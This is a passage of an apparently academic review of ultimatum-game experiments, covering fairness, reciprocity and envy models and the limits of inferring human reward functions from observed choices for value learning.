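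Falk and colleagues conclude that economists should not define the value of an action solely by its consequences while ignoring the alternatives. Defenders of distributional models don't really dispute this. Cooper and Kagel point out that Bolton and Ockenfels, like Fehr and Schmidt, knew that intentions mattered and left them out to keep their models simple. But an observer can't safely apply an envy weight from one setting to another where the proposer has different options.

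Reciprocity models do better, but none of the formulas worked through earlier fits all four rows:

- Rabin's formula rates the 8/2 offer as equally unkind whether the alternative was 5/5 or 2/8. Responders refused much more often in the first case.
- Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's rates it as twice as unkind when the alternative was 2/8. Anyone who refuses in the 5/5 game should therefore refuse in the 2/8 game too, and the data go the other way. Changing what the responder thinks the proposer expected doesn't reverse the ranking, provided the responder would have accepted either alternative.
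- Falk and Fischbacher's puts the 5/5 game first, as it should. But it treats the other three rows alike, and in both the original and the replication responders refused significantly more often in the 2/8 game than in the 10/0 game.

Falk and Fischbacher could fix the last problem by letting blame vary by degrees instead of taking only two values. A proposer who won't take 2 so that a stranger can have 8 has an excuse, but perhaps a weaker one than a proposer whose only alternative was to leave the stranger with nothing. This would require estimating at least one more number for each person.

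Proposers chose 8/2 31 percent of the time when the alternative was 5/5, 73 percent when it was 2/8, and every time when it was 10/0. They may have anticipated how responders would react, but a proposer who cared somewhat about fairness would also choose 8/2 less often when an even split was available.

### What remains when no one is to blame

In the replication, a coin flip removed the proposer's intention but left the offer and the alternative unchanged. Refusals in the 5/5 game fell from 60 to 37 percent, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance and is direct evidence for reciprocity.

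Refusals with the coin flip still varied somewhat with the alternative, from 15 percent in the 10/0 game to 37 percent in the 5/5 game. Güney and Newell take this to show that people care about the fairness of outcomes as well as intentions. But the usual form of inequality aversion can't explain the variation, because it doesn't take the alternatives into account. The variation across the four games also fell just short of conventional statistical significance. If it is real, responders may have been comparing their 2 points with the 5 they had nearly received, and a reward function would need to include that missed payoff too.

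The last row of the table is the best test of a pure distributional preference, because the proposer had no choice that responders could resent, and there was no better offer for them to regret missing. Falk and colleagues found that 8 of 45 responders (18 percent) still refused, which they cite as evidence of inequality aversion. But the same split, in larger units, had produced no refusals among Charness and Rabin's 36 responders. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1 percent of the time.

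Cooper and Kagel suspect that the two experiments' results differ because Charness and Rabin's participants made choices for a role without knowing whether they would end up in it. Other researchers have found that this method reduces inequality aversion. Alternatively, some participants in the menu experiment may not have understood that the proposer had no choice. If so, some of the apparent dislike of inequality was misplaced blame. Practice with feedback would help separate the two explanations, because misplaced blame should fade once people understand the game.

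Some responders who don't blame the proposer may also refuse in order to send a message. In a third experiment, Güney and Newell had 96 responders play repeatedly and announced their replies to other players. Refusals in the no-choice game rose to 49 percent. They reached 74 and 62 percent in the rounds when responders had just met a new partner, then fell to 42 and 17 percent in the rounds that followed. Responders later said they were warning proposers not to offer such a split again. In the other three games, where responders could already judge the proposer's choice, announcing the replies made no clear difference to overall refusal rates.

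Even the way the money is described can affect what responders accept. In a loss-sharing version of the ultimatum game, each player starts with $10 and the pair must divide a loss of $10. If the responder rejects the proposed split, both lose everything. The possible final amounts are the same as in the ordinary game, so a model based only on final amounts predicts the same replies. Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies of ultimatum and dictator games and found that responders demand significantly more when sharing a loss.

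Their proposed repair for the Fehr–Schmidt model multiplies the weight on one's own money by θ and the weights on inequality by ρ whenever people are sharing losses. The lowest share of the original $10 that a responder will agree to keep is then

s = ρα / (θ + 2ρα).

This is the earlier threshold with α multiplied by ρ/θ. Responders demand more if losing increases the weight they put on inequality by a larger factor than the weight they put on money. The repair works, but the observer must know what people count as the starting point before inferring an envy weight from their choices.

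The strategy method, in which responders state their replies in advance, is another complication. Cochard and Flage found that responders demand more under this method, but Cooper and Kagel cite experiments in which the opposite happened. In one of these, a player who had lied about making a fair choice was punished in 9 of 16 cases when participants responded directly, but in only 19 of 69 when they answered in advance. Comparing conditions within one experiment avoids this problem, so the differences between the rows of the menu table are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

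### Offers from a random device or a third party

In 1995, Sally Blount tried another way of removing blame. Her participants stated the smallest offer they would accept from a self-interested player, from a disinterested third party and from a computer that generated offers at random. Cooper and Kagel report that people would accept significantly smaller offers from the computer than from either human source, and that there was no significant difference between the two human sources.

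The result for random offers counts against purely distributional models, because an offer of $2 out of $10 leaves the same gap between the players whoever or whatever proposed it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) found a similar result in a game where the first player can either give money to the second or take some away. Second players rewarded and punished less when dice determined the first move.

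The third-party result is harder for reciprocity models to explain. When a third party proposes the split, the player who would get the larger share didn't choose it. Refusing takes the money from that player and costs the third party nothing, so a responder who only wants to hurt people who were unkind has no reason to refuse. Participants may have suspected the third party of favouring the other player. Or they may have objected to poor treatment by anyone who could have treated them better, which would be closer to the loss of dignity described earlier than to a wish to punish.

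Blount's figures also show that people's apparent values can depend heavily on when the experimenter asks. In the first version, participants set their demands before learning whether they would be proposers or responders, and fewer than 35 percent would accept $1 or less from a self-interested player. In a second version, they knew that they would be responders and saw the distribution from which the offers would come, and more than 60 percent would accept that little. Blount suggests that having a concrete proposal led them to reason in a more self-interested way. Participants still demanded less from random offers than from a self-interested player, so the second version also gave evidence of reciprocity, but the estimated share of people who would turn down $1 fell substantially.

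### Bystanders and messages

With only two players, refusing an offer always removes the inequality between them. Researchers can separate a dislike of inequality from a dislike of the proposer's behaviour by adding a third player, because refusing can then remove one inequality while creating another.

In a 2001 experiment by John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe, a proposer split $15 with two other players. One of those two, chosen at random, then accepted or rejected the split. If that player rejected it, they and the proposer got nothing, but the third player received a consolation payment of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the treatment.

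If an offer gives the proposer $9, the responder $6 and the bystander nothing, accepting scores 6 − 1.5α − 3β under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which halves the weight on each gap when there are three players. If the bystander would receive $12 after a refusal, refusing scores −6α. Since β is below 1, accepting scores higher for every α of zero or more. Bolton and Ockenfels's model also predicts that the responder accepts any positive offer when the consolation payment is positive, because refusing would leave them with nothing while someone else had money. But responders refused 20 percent of the offers when the bystander would receive $12 after a refusal, about the same as the 21 percent they refused when the bystander would receive nothing.

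Responders seem to have ignored the bystander. Cooper and Kagel think this also undermines distributional models' explanation of why people accept very unequal outcomes in competitive markets. That may be too strong, because responders might compare themselves only with the proposer. They still couldn't stop the proposer from getting ahead in a market, so this narrower comparison would fit both the market results and this experiment, although it wouldn't explain why only the proposer matters to them.

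Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Muriel Niederle tested that last point in 2005 with two sets of games. In one set, the proposer split $10 with the responder, and if the responder refused, the bystander got $0, $5 or $10. In the other, the proposer split $10 between the responder and the bystander, keeping nothing, and got $0, $5 or $10 if the responder refused.

In a distributional model, it doesn't matter which of the other two players made the proposal, so the model predicts no difference between the two sets. Responders refused significantly more often when the proposer was keeping the rest of the money, whatever the payment after a refusal. They were also reluctant to refuse a low offer when a refusal would have paid the proposer $5 or $10, which fits a wish not to reward unkindness. However, some responders refused $3 or less even when the proposer had no money at stake. A model based only on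 reciprocity can't explain those refusals, because the bystander, who stood to get most of the $10, had done nothing to deserve punishment. Cooper and Kagel conclude that intentions probably matter more than the distribution, but that the distribution's role is still far from zero.

Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser found in 2005 that some of the motive for rejecting low offers is not financial. They let some responders send the proposer a written message along with their reply. For offers of 20 percent or less, the rejection rate was 60 percent without messages and 32 percent with them, and responders expressed negative emotions in about 80 percent of those cases. The option to write didn't change anyone's possible earnings, so models based only on money predict no effect.

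Cooper and Kagel interpret this to mean that responders want to punish a stingy proposer, and that fewer are willing to give up money to do it once they can use a few harsh words instead. Responders may instead want the proposer to know what they think, whether or not the proposer suffers. Under either interpretation, an observer who saw only the games without messages would overestimate how much people want to reduce the proposer's earnings.

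### Refusals that leave the proposer's money alone

The impunity game directly tests whether responders refuse offers to reduce the proposer's earnings. The responder can refuse their own share, but the proposer keeps theirs regardless. With an 8/2 split, accepting scores 2 − 6α in the Fehr–Schmidt model and refusing scores −8α, since the responder gives up $2 and ends up further behind. An envious responder would therefore accept. So would one who wanted to punish the proposer, because refusing costs the proposer nothing.

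Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick used such a game in 1995 and also ran a treatment that hid the responder's decisions from the experimenter. In the ordinary ultimatum game, 30 percent of outcomes matched what purely selfish players would do. Hiding the decisions raised this to 46 percent, while removing the power to punish raised it to nearly 100 percent. These results favored both inequality aversion and reciprocity over the idea that people refuse mainly to impress the experimenter.

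Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, got a very different result: 30 to 40 percent of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version of the impunity game, where the proposer would never learn of the refusal. Responders who refused in that version gave up money without hurting the proposer, reducing inequality or sending a message. Yamagishi and colleagues attribute this to an emotional commitment to refuse unfair treatment whatever the consequences. The flat penalty for accepting a low offer, or the loss of dignity worth D dollars, would produce the same choices, since neither depends on what happens to the proposer.

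Defenders of social-preference models have replied by questioning the method. Responders in impunity games may learn to expect low offers, because proposers have nothing to fear from rejection, so a low offer surprises them less than it would in the ultimatum game. Researchers can equalise the offers by having a computer make them or by showing participants only unfair ones, but then participants may doubt that a real person is getting the money. Separately, Yamagishi and colleagues noted that Bolton and Zwick's instructions had not described the choice in terms of accepting and rejecting.

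Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, designed an experiment to meet these objections. They brought 156 students to a laboratory in Utrecht, half as proposers and half as responders, and rematched them at random for 48 games. In each game, the proposer chose between an even split and an 80–20 split, and only the responder knew whether the proposer would lose their share if the offer was refused. Offers were therefore equally generous whether or not a refusal would affect the proposer. The offers also came from real people, and the instructions kept the words "accept" and "reject".

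Responders refused 33.3 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger in the impunity game (an average of 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4), perhaps because they could do nothing about the unfair offers. Facial sensors detected slight frowning at unfair offers, but people who frowned more were no more likely to refuse. Buskens and colleagues conclude that responders refuse because of what refusal achieves, not because anger overrides their judgement.

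The difference between the two games is good evidence for social preferences, since the experimenters assigned each responder to both. The evidence about emotions is weaker. Participants rated their anger only after all 48 games, and the link between frowning and refusing is a correlation. Playing so many games may also have dulled a reaction that would be stronger to a first insulting offer. Yamagishi and colleagues included one-shot games among their experiments, which might explain some of the difference in the impunity results.

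Other experiments fall between these positions. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports that participants dividing ¥50 refused offers of ¥15 or less more often in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game, although they rated unfair offers as less fair in the impunity game. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* reports that some people refused even when the proposer wouldn't find out, and more refused when the proposer would.

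Buskens and colleagues cautiously favour reciprocity over inequality aversion as the explanation, though they did not set out to separate the two. If people refused in order to restore equality, their anger should have eased once both players had nothing, but their frowning suggested that it persisted. Envy should also have predicted refusals as well as anger did, but it did not. Participants whom a separate test classed as prosocial, meaning that they also valued other people's payoffs, refused 46 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game, while individualistic participants refused 27 percent. An observer who took each refusal as a sign of general ill will towards others would wrongly conclude that the prosocial participants bore more ill will than the individualistic ones.

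The two sets of impunity results give a rough range for the share of ultimatum game refusals that can be explained without a wish to lower the proposer's payoff. If everyone who refuses under impunity would also refuse in the ultimatum game, that share is about a fifth in the Utrecht experiment and about half in Yamagishi and colleagues' experiments. A model that explains refusals only by a negative weight on the proposer's payoff would misclassify all of these refusals as spite.

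## Rejection as a bargaining policy or a mistake

A responder who only wants money may still gain by refusing some offers, provided that proposers know in advance which ones. Proposers will offer $1 to someone who accepts anything and $5 to someone who refuses everything below $5. On this reading, a refusal is part of the responder's bargaining and isn't evidence that they care about fairness or want revenge.

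### Refusing often enough to make low offers unprofitable

Refusing everything below $5 is a fragile plan. If the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer honestly thinks $4.99 is, both go home with nothing. An early post by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests accepting a bargain that seems unfair only if the other side also ends up with less than the fair bargain would have given it. Yudkowsky later turned this into a formula for the ultimatum game. The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a smaller offer of q dollars with probability

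p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

For a $4 offer, p is (5/6)^1.01, or about 0.83. The proposer keeps $6 about 83 percent of the time and so earns $4.99 on average. An even split would have brought $5, so the proposer gains nothing by lowballing. The responder earns $3.33 on average.

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 from every offer up to $5 and have no reason to prefer the fair one. With an exponent of 1.01, the proposer's expected payoff falls slightly as the offer gets lower. A commenter on the early post explains that this small loss matters because an exactly indifferent proposer might choose the unfair offer out of mild spite or by accident.

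The table compares this policy with the replies of Calvillo and Burgeno's students.

| Offer | Policy accepts | Proposer expects | Students accepted | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

The students accepted $4 offers about as often as the policy would, but they accepted lower offers far less often. Yudkowsky noticed that they left the proposer with about as much, on average, as the proposer had offered them. Under that rule, a responder would accept an offer of q with probability q/(10 − q), which is 43 percent for $3 and 25 percent for $2. Both figures are within two percentage points of the students' acceptance rates, though the students accepted $4 and $1 more often than the rule predicts.

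Yudkowsky calls this pattern more vengeful than the formula and suggests that ordinary responders might refuse more often to make up for "doves", who accept low offers readily. If ordinary responders accept $3 with probability 0.7 and doves with probability 0.9, a proposer does better by offering $3 than $5 once more than one responder in 14 is a dove. But the students' average already includes any doves among them. Offering $3 becomes less profitable than offering $5 when the whole group accepts fewer than about 69 percent of the $3 offers. The students accepted 45 percent, so they gave up more money than deterrence required.

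The students don't seem to have been randomising either. At least two thirds of them refused all four $1 offers, but only about 4 percent would have done so under the formula. This matters less because a proposer who meets a stranger can't tell whether that person is randomising or belongs to a population of people with different fixed minimums. As a commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* points out, any sensible acceptance rule is equivalent to drawing a minimum acceptable offer at random. Such a population could deter low offers without any member intending it, but the observer would still have to explain why each person has the minimum they have.

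The arithmetic doesn't explain why the fair amount is $5. A responder could accept any offer q below $9 with a probability just under 1/(10 − q), and a proposer who knew this would do best to offer $9. Yudkowsky answers that proposers need a policy too. A proposer facing someone who takes only $9 could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so that the responder expects $4.50 and gains nothing from the inflated demand. These policies protect an even split once both sides regard it as fair. Yudkowsky treats the even split as a natural meeting point but acknowledges that no one has derived it formally. The policy reading therefore needs a shared idea of fairness, in the sense of a belief about where other people will settle rather than enjoyment of a fair result.

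An observer who uses the logit choice rule would misread someone following the formula. With a reward of money alone and a precision k of 0.3, the rule predicts acceptance rates of 77, 71, 65 and 57 percent for offers of $4, $3, $2 and $1, all within seven percentage points of the policy. The observer would conclude that the responder likes money and makes many mistakes. A helper that "corrected" the mistakes by accepting every offer would remove the proposer's reason to offer $5.

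### Policies in anonymous games

A refusal can't improve an offer that the proposer has already made. Yudkowsky argues for refusing anyway, using logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses its reply as though the choice also determined what others predict it will be. This makes sense for programs that can read each other's code. Yudkowsky concedes that people in a laboratory can't do this, but suggests that they may have evolved an instinct to behave the same way.

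One commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* imagines players whose nicknames change after every game, and asks whether anyone should still refuse an offer of one cent. The post's author replies that if people accepted such offers, proposers would offer one cent every time. This is a good reason for responders as a group to refuse, but a weaker one for any individual, because a stranger's expectations don't depend on what one responder does. The author compares the problem to overfishing, where each person who holds back gives something up and mostly benefits others.

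Yudkowsky's main evidence from real players is that they refuse $2 less often when the proposer couldn't have offered more. A dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain this, but reciprocity can, so reciprocity and a deterrent policy have to be compared where their predictions differ. In the menu experiments described earlier, a proposer who could have split 10 points evenly gains by keeping 8 unless responders refuse more than 37.5 percent of the time. Responders refused 44 percent of the time in the original and 60 percent in the replication, as a deterrent policy requires. When the alternative was to keep only 2 points, responders would have had to refuse more than 75 percent of the time to make proposers choose it. They refused 27 and 42 percent of the time, so they lost points and 8/2 was still the proposer's best choice.

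Responders who reject offers as a bargaining policy have no reason to refuse when the proposer has nothing better to offer, yet between 9 and 18 percent of responders refused in that situation. And 37 percent refused an 8/2 split after a coin flip that could have produced an even split, though no bargaining policy can influence a coin. The menu effects therefore aren't better evidence for a bargaining policy than for reciprocity.

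*Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?* (2023) offers another explanation of rejection that doesn't assume a taste for fairness. It uses a theory of regret to derive refusal as rational punishment, and to explain the effects of the proposer's alternatives and of higher stakes. It proposes experiments to distinguish regret from fairness. An observer who adopted this account would have to model regret instead of fairness.

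### Habits from repeated dealings

Refusing low offers is usually beneficial outside the laboratory, where people meet again and learn how others have behaved. Aumann (2008), in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, argues that people follow rules that work well on the whole, rather than calculating the best act each time. The rule here is "don't let people kick you in the stomach". Aumann compares the ultimatum game to an experiment by the entomologist Andreas Bertsch, who put nectar only in blue artificial flowers and later moved it to yellow ones. The bees kept visiting the blue flowers until they starved. Their rule had served them well in nature, where nectar doesn't move from flowers of one colour to flowers of another. Aumann would advise a student to accept an offer of 20 marks out of 100, but admits that he might refuse it himself.

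In this account, pride and the desire for revenge make people follow the rule, as hunger makes them eat. Hunger evolved because food keeps people alive, but a hungry person really wants to eat. Similarly, the desire for revenge could have evolved to protect reputations even if the responder now values revenge for its own sake. The account therefore doesn't settle what a refusal reveals about the responder's values.

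A stronger version holds that responders mistake the one-shot game for a repeated one. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reply that people distinguish the two very well. In an experiment they describe, responders played ten ultimatum games against different proposers in each of two conditions. Proposers saw the responder's full record of earlier replies in one condition and none of it in the other. 82 percent of responders raised the smallest offer they would accept when they could build a reputation, and they did so immediately. No one lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

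So people use refusals as a policy when it benefits them, and they recognise when it does. This rules out a habit that ignores circumstances, but not a habit that people correct only partly. When people still refuse with no reputation to build, it may be because they haven't fully corrected the habit or because they actually want to punish.

Fehr and Henrich also asked 120 participants in anonymous one-shot experiments whether they had believed the instructions, and 96 percent said they had. The experiments were about contributing to a shared fund, not bargaining, but the answers suggest that few people expected to meet again. But even a small doubt might matter. If refusing $2 would raise later offers from $2 to $5, it pays when the chance of one more game is above two thirds, or when the chance of ten more games is above one in fifteen. Fehr and Henrich complain that appeals to unconscious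 doubts are too vague to test. That seems fair, and a weak version of the habit account remains unrefuted mainly because no one has stated it precisely enough.

Their own explanation, strong reciprocity, is a willingness to make sacrifices both to reward kindness and to punish unfairness. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* disputes that these two tendencies occur in the same people. If they don't, a person's refusal of an offer is poor evidence of whether they would repay a favour.

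### Whether fairness belongs in the reward function

The policy and habit readings treat fairness as part of how people choose, not as part of the reward function. A 2018 Alignment Forum post, *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, argues that some fairness must be part of how people choose. In a bargaining game, many outcomes are efficient, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing, and people use fairness to settle on one. If their scores for outcomes already included fairness, those scores would define a new game. That game might also have many efficient outcomes, and the players would then need something outside the scores to choose between them. The post concludes that human values are partly "a part of the decisionmaking process itself".

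One commenter answers that a utility function can include fairness. The commenter thinks the difficulty is that each player's best strategy depends on the other's, which has nothing to do with utility functions. In this view, perfectly selfish players would not value fairness and would imitate it only to avoid refusals. The post's author replies that people faced with this regress "can literally just do something", and that what they do reflects their values. Another commenter objects that the outcome also depends on the players' ability to model each other, which people don't usually count as a value.

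Suppose the responder has an envy weight α of 0.5 in the Fehr–Schmidt model and the proposer cares only about money. The responder then prefers any offer above $2.50 to a refusal. Every split that gives the responder between $2.50 and $10 is better for both players than no deal, so the responder could plan to hold out for $3, $4 or $5. The post is therefore right that adding envy to the score narrows the range of possible plans without choosing one. But once the proposer has offered $3, the score is enough to determine the reply, so the commenters are right about single replies, which are what the observer usually sees.

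*Cooperative Oracles* defines each player's utility function separately from its "fair set", which contains the outcomes in which the player doesn't feel exploited. A commenter on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* is less sure that the two can be separated, because fairness seems to matter even when the other person has no power to punish. Gifts in dictator games support this, since people give even though giving has no use as a bargaining policy.

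The wider complaint continues in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which criticises the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible. It adds that methods for training language models on people's preferences treat those preferences, and the values that shape them, as uniform and fixed.

### Anger, confusion and lack of reflection

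A refusal might also be a mistake that the responder would not have made if they had been calmer or had understood the game better. Calvillo and Burgeno gave their students the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Yudkowsky read their graph as showing that high scorers accepted 92 percent of $4 offers, 51 percent of $3 offers, 33 percent of $2 offers and 26 percent of $1 offers. They accepted more than the average student at every level, but still refused two thirds of the $2 offers. Even if reflection does cause people to accept more offers, a lack of it could explain only a small part of the refusals.

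The same figures make it hard to see refusal as a shrewd policy that careful thinkers discover. A proposer facing the high scorers would expect to earn $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, so it was the most reflective students who made the slightly lower offer profitable.

Fehr and Henrich doubt that blind anger is responsible. They cite an experiment in which several responders could compete for the same offer, and the proposer lost the money only if all of them refused. Responders rejected a 20 percent offer with probability 0.8 when they were alone and 0.15 when there were five. Those who expected all the others to refuse were as likely to refuse as a lone responder. Someone in a blind rage wouldn't consider whether refusing would hurt the proposer. Anger may still play a part, since angry people can notice whether revenge is possible. But a refusal made in anger isn't necessarily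 a mistake, because the responder may be just as glad of it the next day.

Confusion is also a problem for the logit rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that following the rule perfectly requires knowing exactly what each option is worth to you, which a newcomer to the game may not. The paper also analyzes people who are still learning. Knowing that their choices will eventually be about as good as the best fixed choice is not generally enough to recover all their preferences, because they may reveal little about the options they learn to avoid. If they follow the logit rule, the error in the inferred preferences has a limit that depends on how often they have faced each situation. This is a problem in bargaining because proposers seldom make very low offers, so the limit is looser for responses to those offers.

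### Why simplicity cannot separate values from mistakes

Each of these readings combines something the responder wants with a way of choosing, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. They prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour by noting that some planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour.

Take a responder who refuses $2 and accepts $5. All these pairs fit:

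| What the responder wants | How the responder chooses | Was refusing $2 a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Money, without falling far behind | Takes the best option | No |
| Money | Takes the best option unless angry | Yes |
| Money | Follows a rule that usually pays | Yes, on this occasion |
| To do exactly what they did | Takes the best option | No |
| Nothing | Acts this way regardless | No |
| To avoid doing what they did | Takes the worst option | Yes |
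| To lose money and fall far behind | Takes the worst option | Yes |

The last four rows are absurd, but preferring simple explanations does little to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A program can obtain the behaviour by running the planner from any pair that fits on its reward function. A few more lines then turn the behaviour into a reward of 1 for whatever the person did, or into a planner that always does it. The programs for the fourth, fifth and sixth rows therefore need never be much longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits. The seventh row reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first, as in the earlier example with a negative k, which also takes only a few more lines.

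Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible pairs are longer than the absurd ones, because they must include detailed judgements about when and how badly people err. An account of anger in bargaining, for instance, would have to specify which offers provoke it and how strongly. However, a pair's length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any chosen pair short.

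Better data can't help, because the proofs already assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. An observer that assumes nothing about planners also can't guarantee much when it helps the person. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. If it had to reply to the $2 offer on the responder's behalf, the safest choice would be to toss a coin.

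People often agree about whether someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One such assumption might be that a person wants what they would choose if they were calm and fully understood the game. Many people would accept that, but it is a claim about what should count as someone's values, so no number of refusals could confirm it.

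*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people's rewards and behaviour are related by watching them on tasks where their rewards are already known. Suppose a group takes $2 over nothing 98 percent of the time when no one else is involved. Their precision k is then ln(0.98/0.02)/2, or about 1.95. If they accept $2 out of $10 only 27 percent of the time, something worth about $2.51 must weigh against accepting. But this assumes people choose as reliably in front of a stingy proposer as they do alone. If anger halved k, the estimate would be $3.02. And if anger pushed them towards refusing against their own wishes, the $2.51 would measure the effect of anger rather than something they value.

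### When the assumed way of choosing is slightly wrong

No one has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct model yields nearly correct rewards, meaning rewards that rank courses of action in nearly the right order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this is often not guaranteed. Reward functions that rank actions very differently can produce almost identical behaviour under any model in which choices change smoothly with rewards, including the logit rule. For example, a responder who accepts 50.1 percent of offers slightly prefers accepting, while one who accepts 49.9 percent slightly prefers refusing, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference.

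Skalse and Abate also prove that, for choices made over time, any error in the observer's assumptions about how much people discount future rewards, or about how actions affect what happens next, can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. This matters for repeated bargaining, where someone may refuse an offer today to get better ones later. Their results concern the worst case across a wide range of reward functions, and they note that a narrower range might avoid the problem. An observer who considers only reward functions with money and one social term has narrowed the range a great deal, but this doesn't help if the responder's real motive is outside it.

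Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also find that small, carefully chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that there is a single best-fitting reward function, is usually false.

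Simulations suggest that the choice of model matters in practice. In *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that simulated people followed the logit rule made it far harder to infer their rewards than their irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An observer using the logit rule concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much larger. An observer who knew how far the person could see could still learn from the choice, and some kinds of irrationality even made rewards easier to infer.

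A wrong value of k is less dangerous. Skalse and Abate note that the logit rule tolerates any positive error in k, because the error only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the resulting loss, measured by how far the person's behaviour falls short of what the observer's model treats as best, grows at most with the square of the mismatch. But the error does matter if the observer fixes the value of a dollar at one and takes k from another task. In the example above, halving k raised the apparent cost of accepting from $2.51 to $3.02, because the value of a dollar couldn't rescale with the other values.

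Horter and colleagues propose varying k with the response, so that a choice likely to reflect a bias counts for less. To apply this to refusals, the observer would need to know which ones reflect a bias. Giving less weight to every angry refusal would also discount sincere objections to unfair treatment.

The purpose of the inference affects how much these errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system built only to imitate someone can work well with the wrong rewards, while one meant to learn what the person wants cannot. They also cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that an observer who is wrong about which options a person was choosing between can make catastrophic errors. If a responder in the ultimatum game is choosing a rule for every offer they might receive, an observer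 who thinks the choice is between $2 and nothing has the wrong options.

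## Estimates of how much people care about unequal payoffs

Economists who estimate social preferences usually assume that people care about money plus one or two social terms, most often using the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of the formula's two weights from 40 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and computer science. They estimated a mean of 0.467 for the envy weight α and 0.331 for the guilt weight β. With 95 percent probability, the true mean lies between 0.302 and 0.642 for envy and between 0.266 and 0.396 for guilt.

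Someone with the average guilt weight who is ahead would pay up to 49 cents to give the other person a dollar. Someone with the average envy weight who is behind would pay up to 32 cents to take a dollar away from the other person. Nunnari and Pozzi give 87 cents for the second figure because they divide α by 1 − α. Under their own formula the divisor should be 1 + α, since the payment itself puts the person further behind.

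The individual estimates vary far more widely than the intervals, which describe uncertainty about the means. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, and the median was only 0.12. Nunnari and Pozzi attribute about 42 percent of the variation in α to differences within studies and 58 percent to differences between them, so sampling error accounts for almost none of it. Running the same experiments with more people would therefore do little to make the estimates agree.

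The estimates also fit poorly with two of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. They assumed that people mind being behind (α) at least as much as being ahead (β), but β was greater than or equal to α in 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates. They also assumed that α and β rise together, but the correlation between them was 0.04.

Imprecise studies that found large negative values of α seem to be missing from the literature. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for this, the mean fell to 0.340. The gap may come from selective publication or from the way α is measured. A responder who accepts every offer in an ultimatum game might have no envy or might be glad that the proposer gets more, and researchers often record both as an α of zero. They can use refusals to estimate how much someone dislikes another person's gain, but they can't tell from acceptances how much someone likes it.

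### From the average weight to a refusal

A responder with an α of 0.467 rejects any share below about 24 percent, according to the threshold formula derived earlier, α/(1 + 2α). The interval for the mean gives thresholds from 19 to 28 percent, and the corrected mean gives 20 percent. A responder with the average weight would therefore refuse $2 out of $10 and accept $3. In most experiments, acceptance drops at roughly this point, although gradually.

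Random error or differences between people could blur a sharp threshold in this way. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 article assumed four types of people: 30 percent with an α of 0, 30 percent with 0.5, 30 percent with 1 and 10 percent with 4. In later articles on contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors used two types, 60 percent with an α of 0 and 40 percent with an α of 2. The table shows how often each population would accept an offer if no one made mistakes.

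| Offer out of $10 | Everyone at 0.467 | Four types (1999) | Two types (later articles) | Calvillo and Burgeno's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| $4 | 100% | 90% | 60–100% | 79% |
| $3 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| $2 | 0% | 30% | 60% | 27% |
| $1 | 0% | 30% | 60% | 20% |

The four-type population has a mean envy weight (α) of 0.85, almost the same as the two-type population's 0.80, yet its members refuse $2 offers far more often. The average envy weight alone is therefore not enough to predict how many people will refuse an offer.

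Calculating a threshold from the average weight, α, also overstates the average threshold. The threshold rises ever more slowly as α rises, so a few very envious people raise the average α a lot but the average threshold only a little. In the four-type population, the average threshold is 22 percent, while a person with the average α would have a threshold of 31 percent.

### The dispute over the original weights

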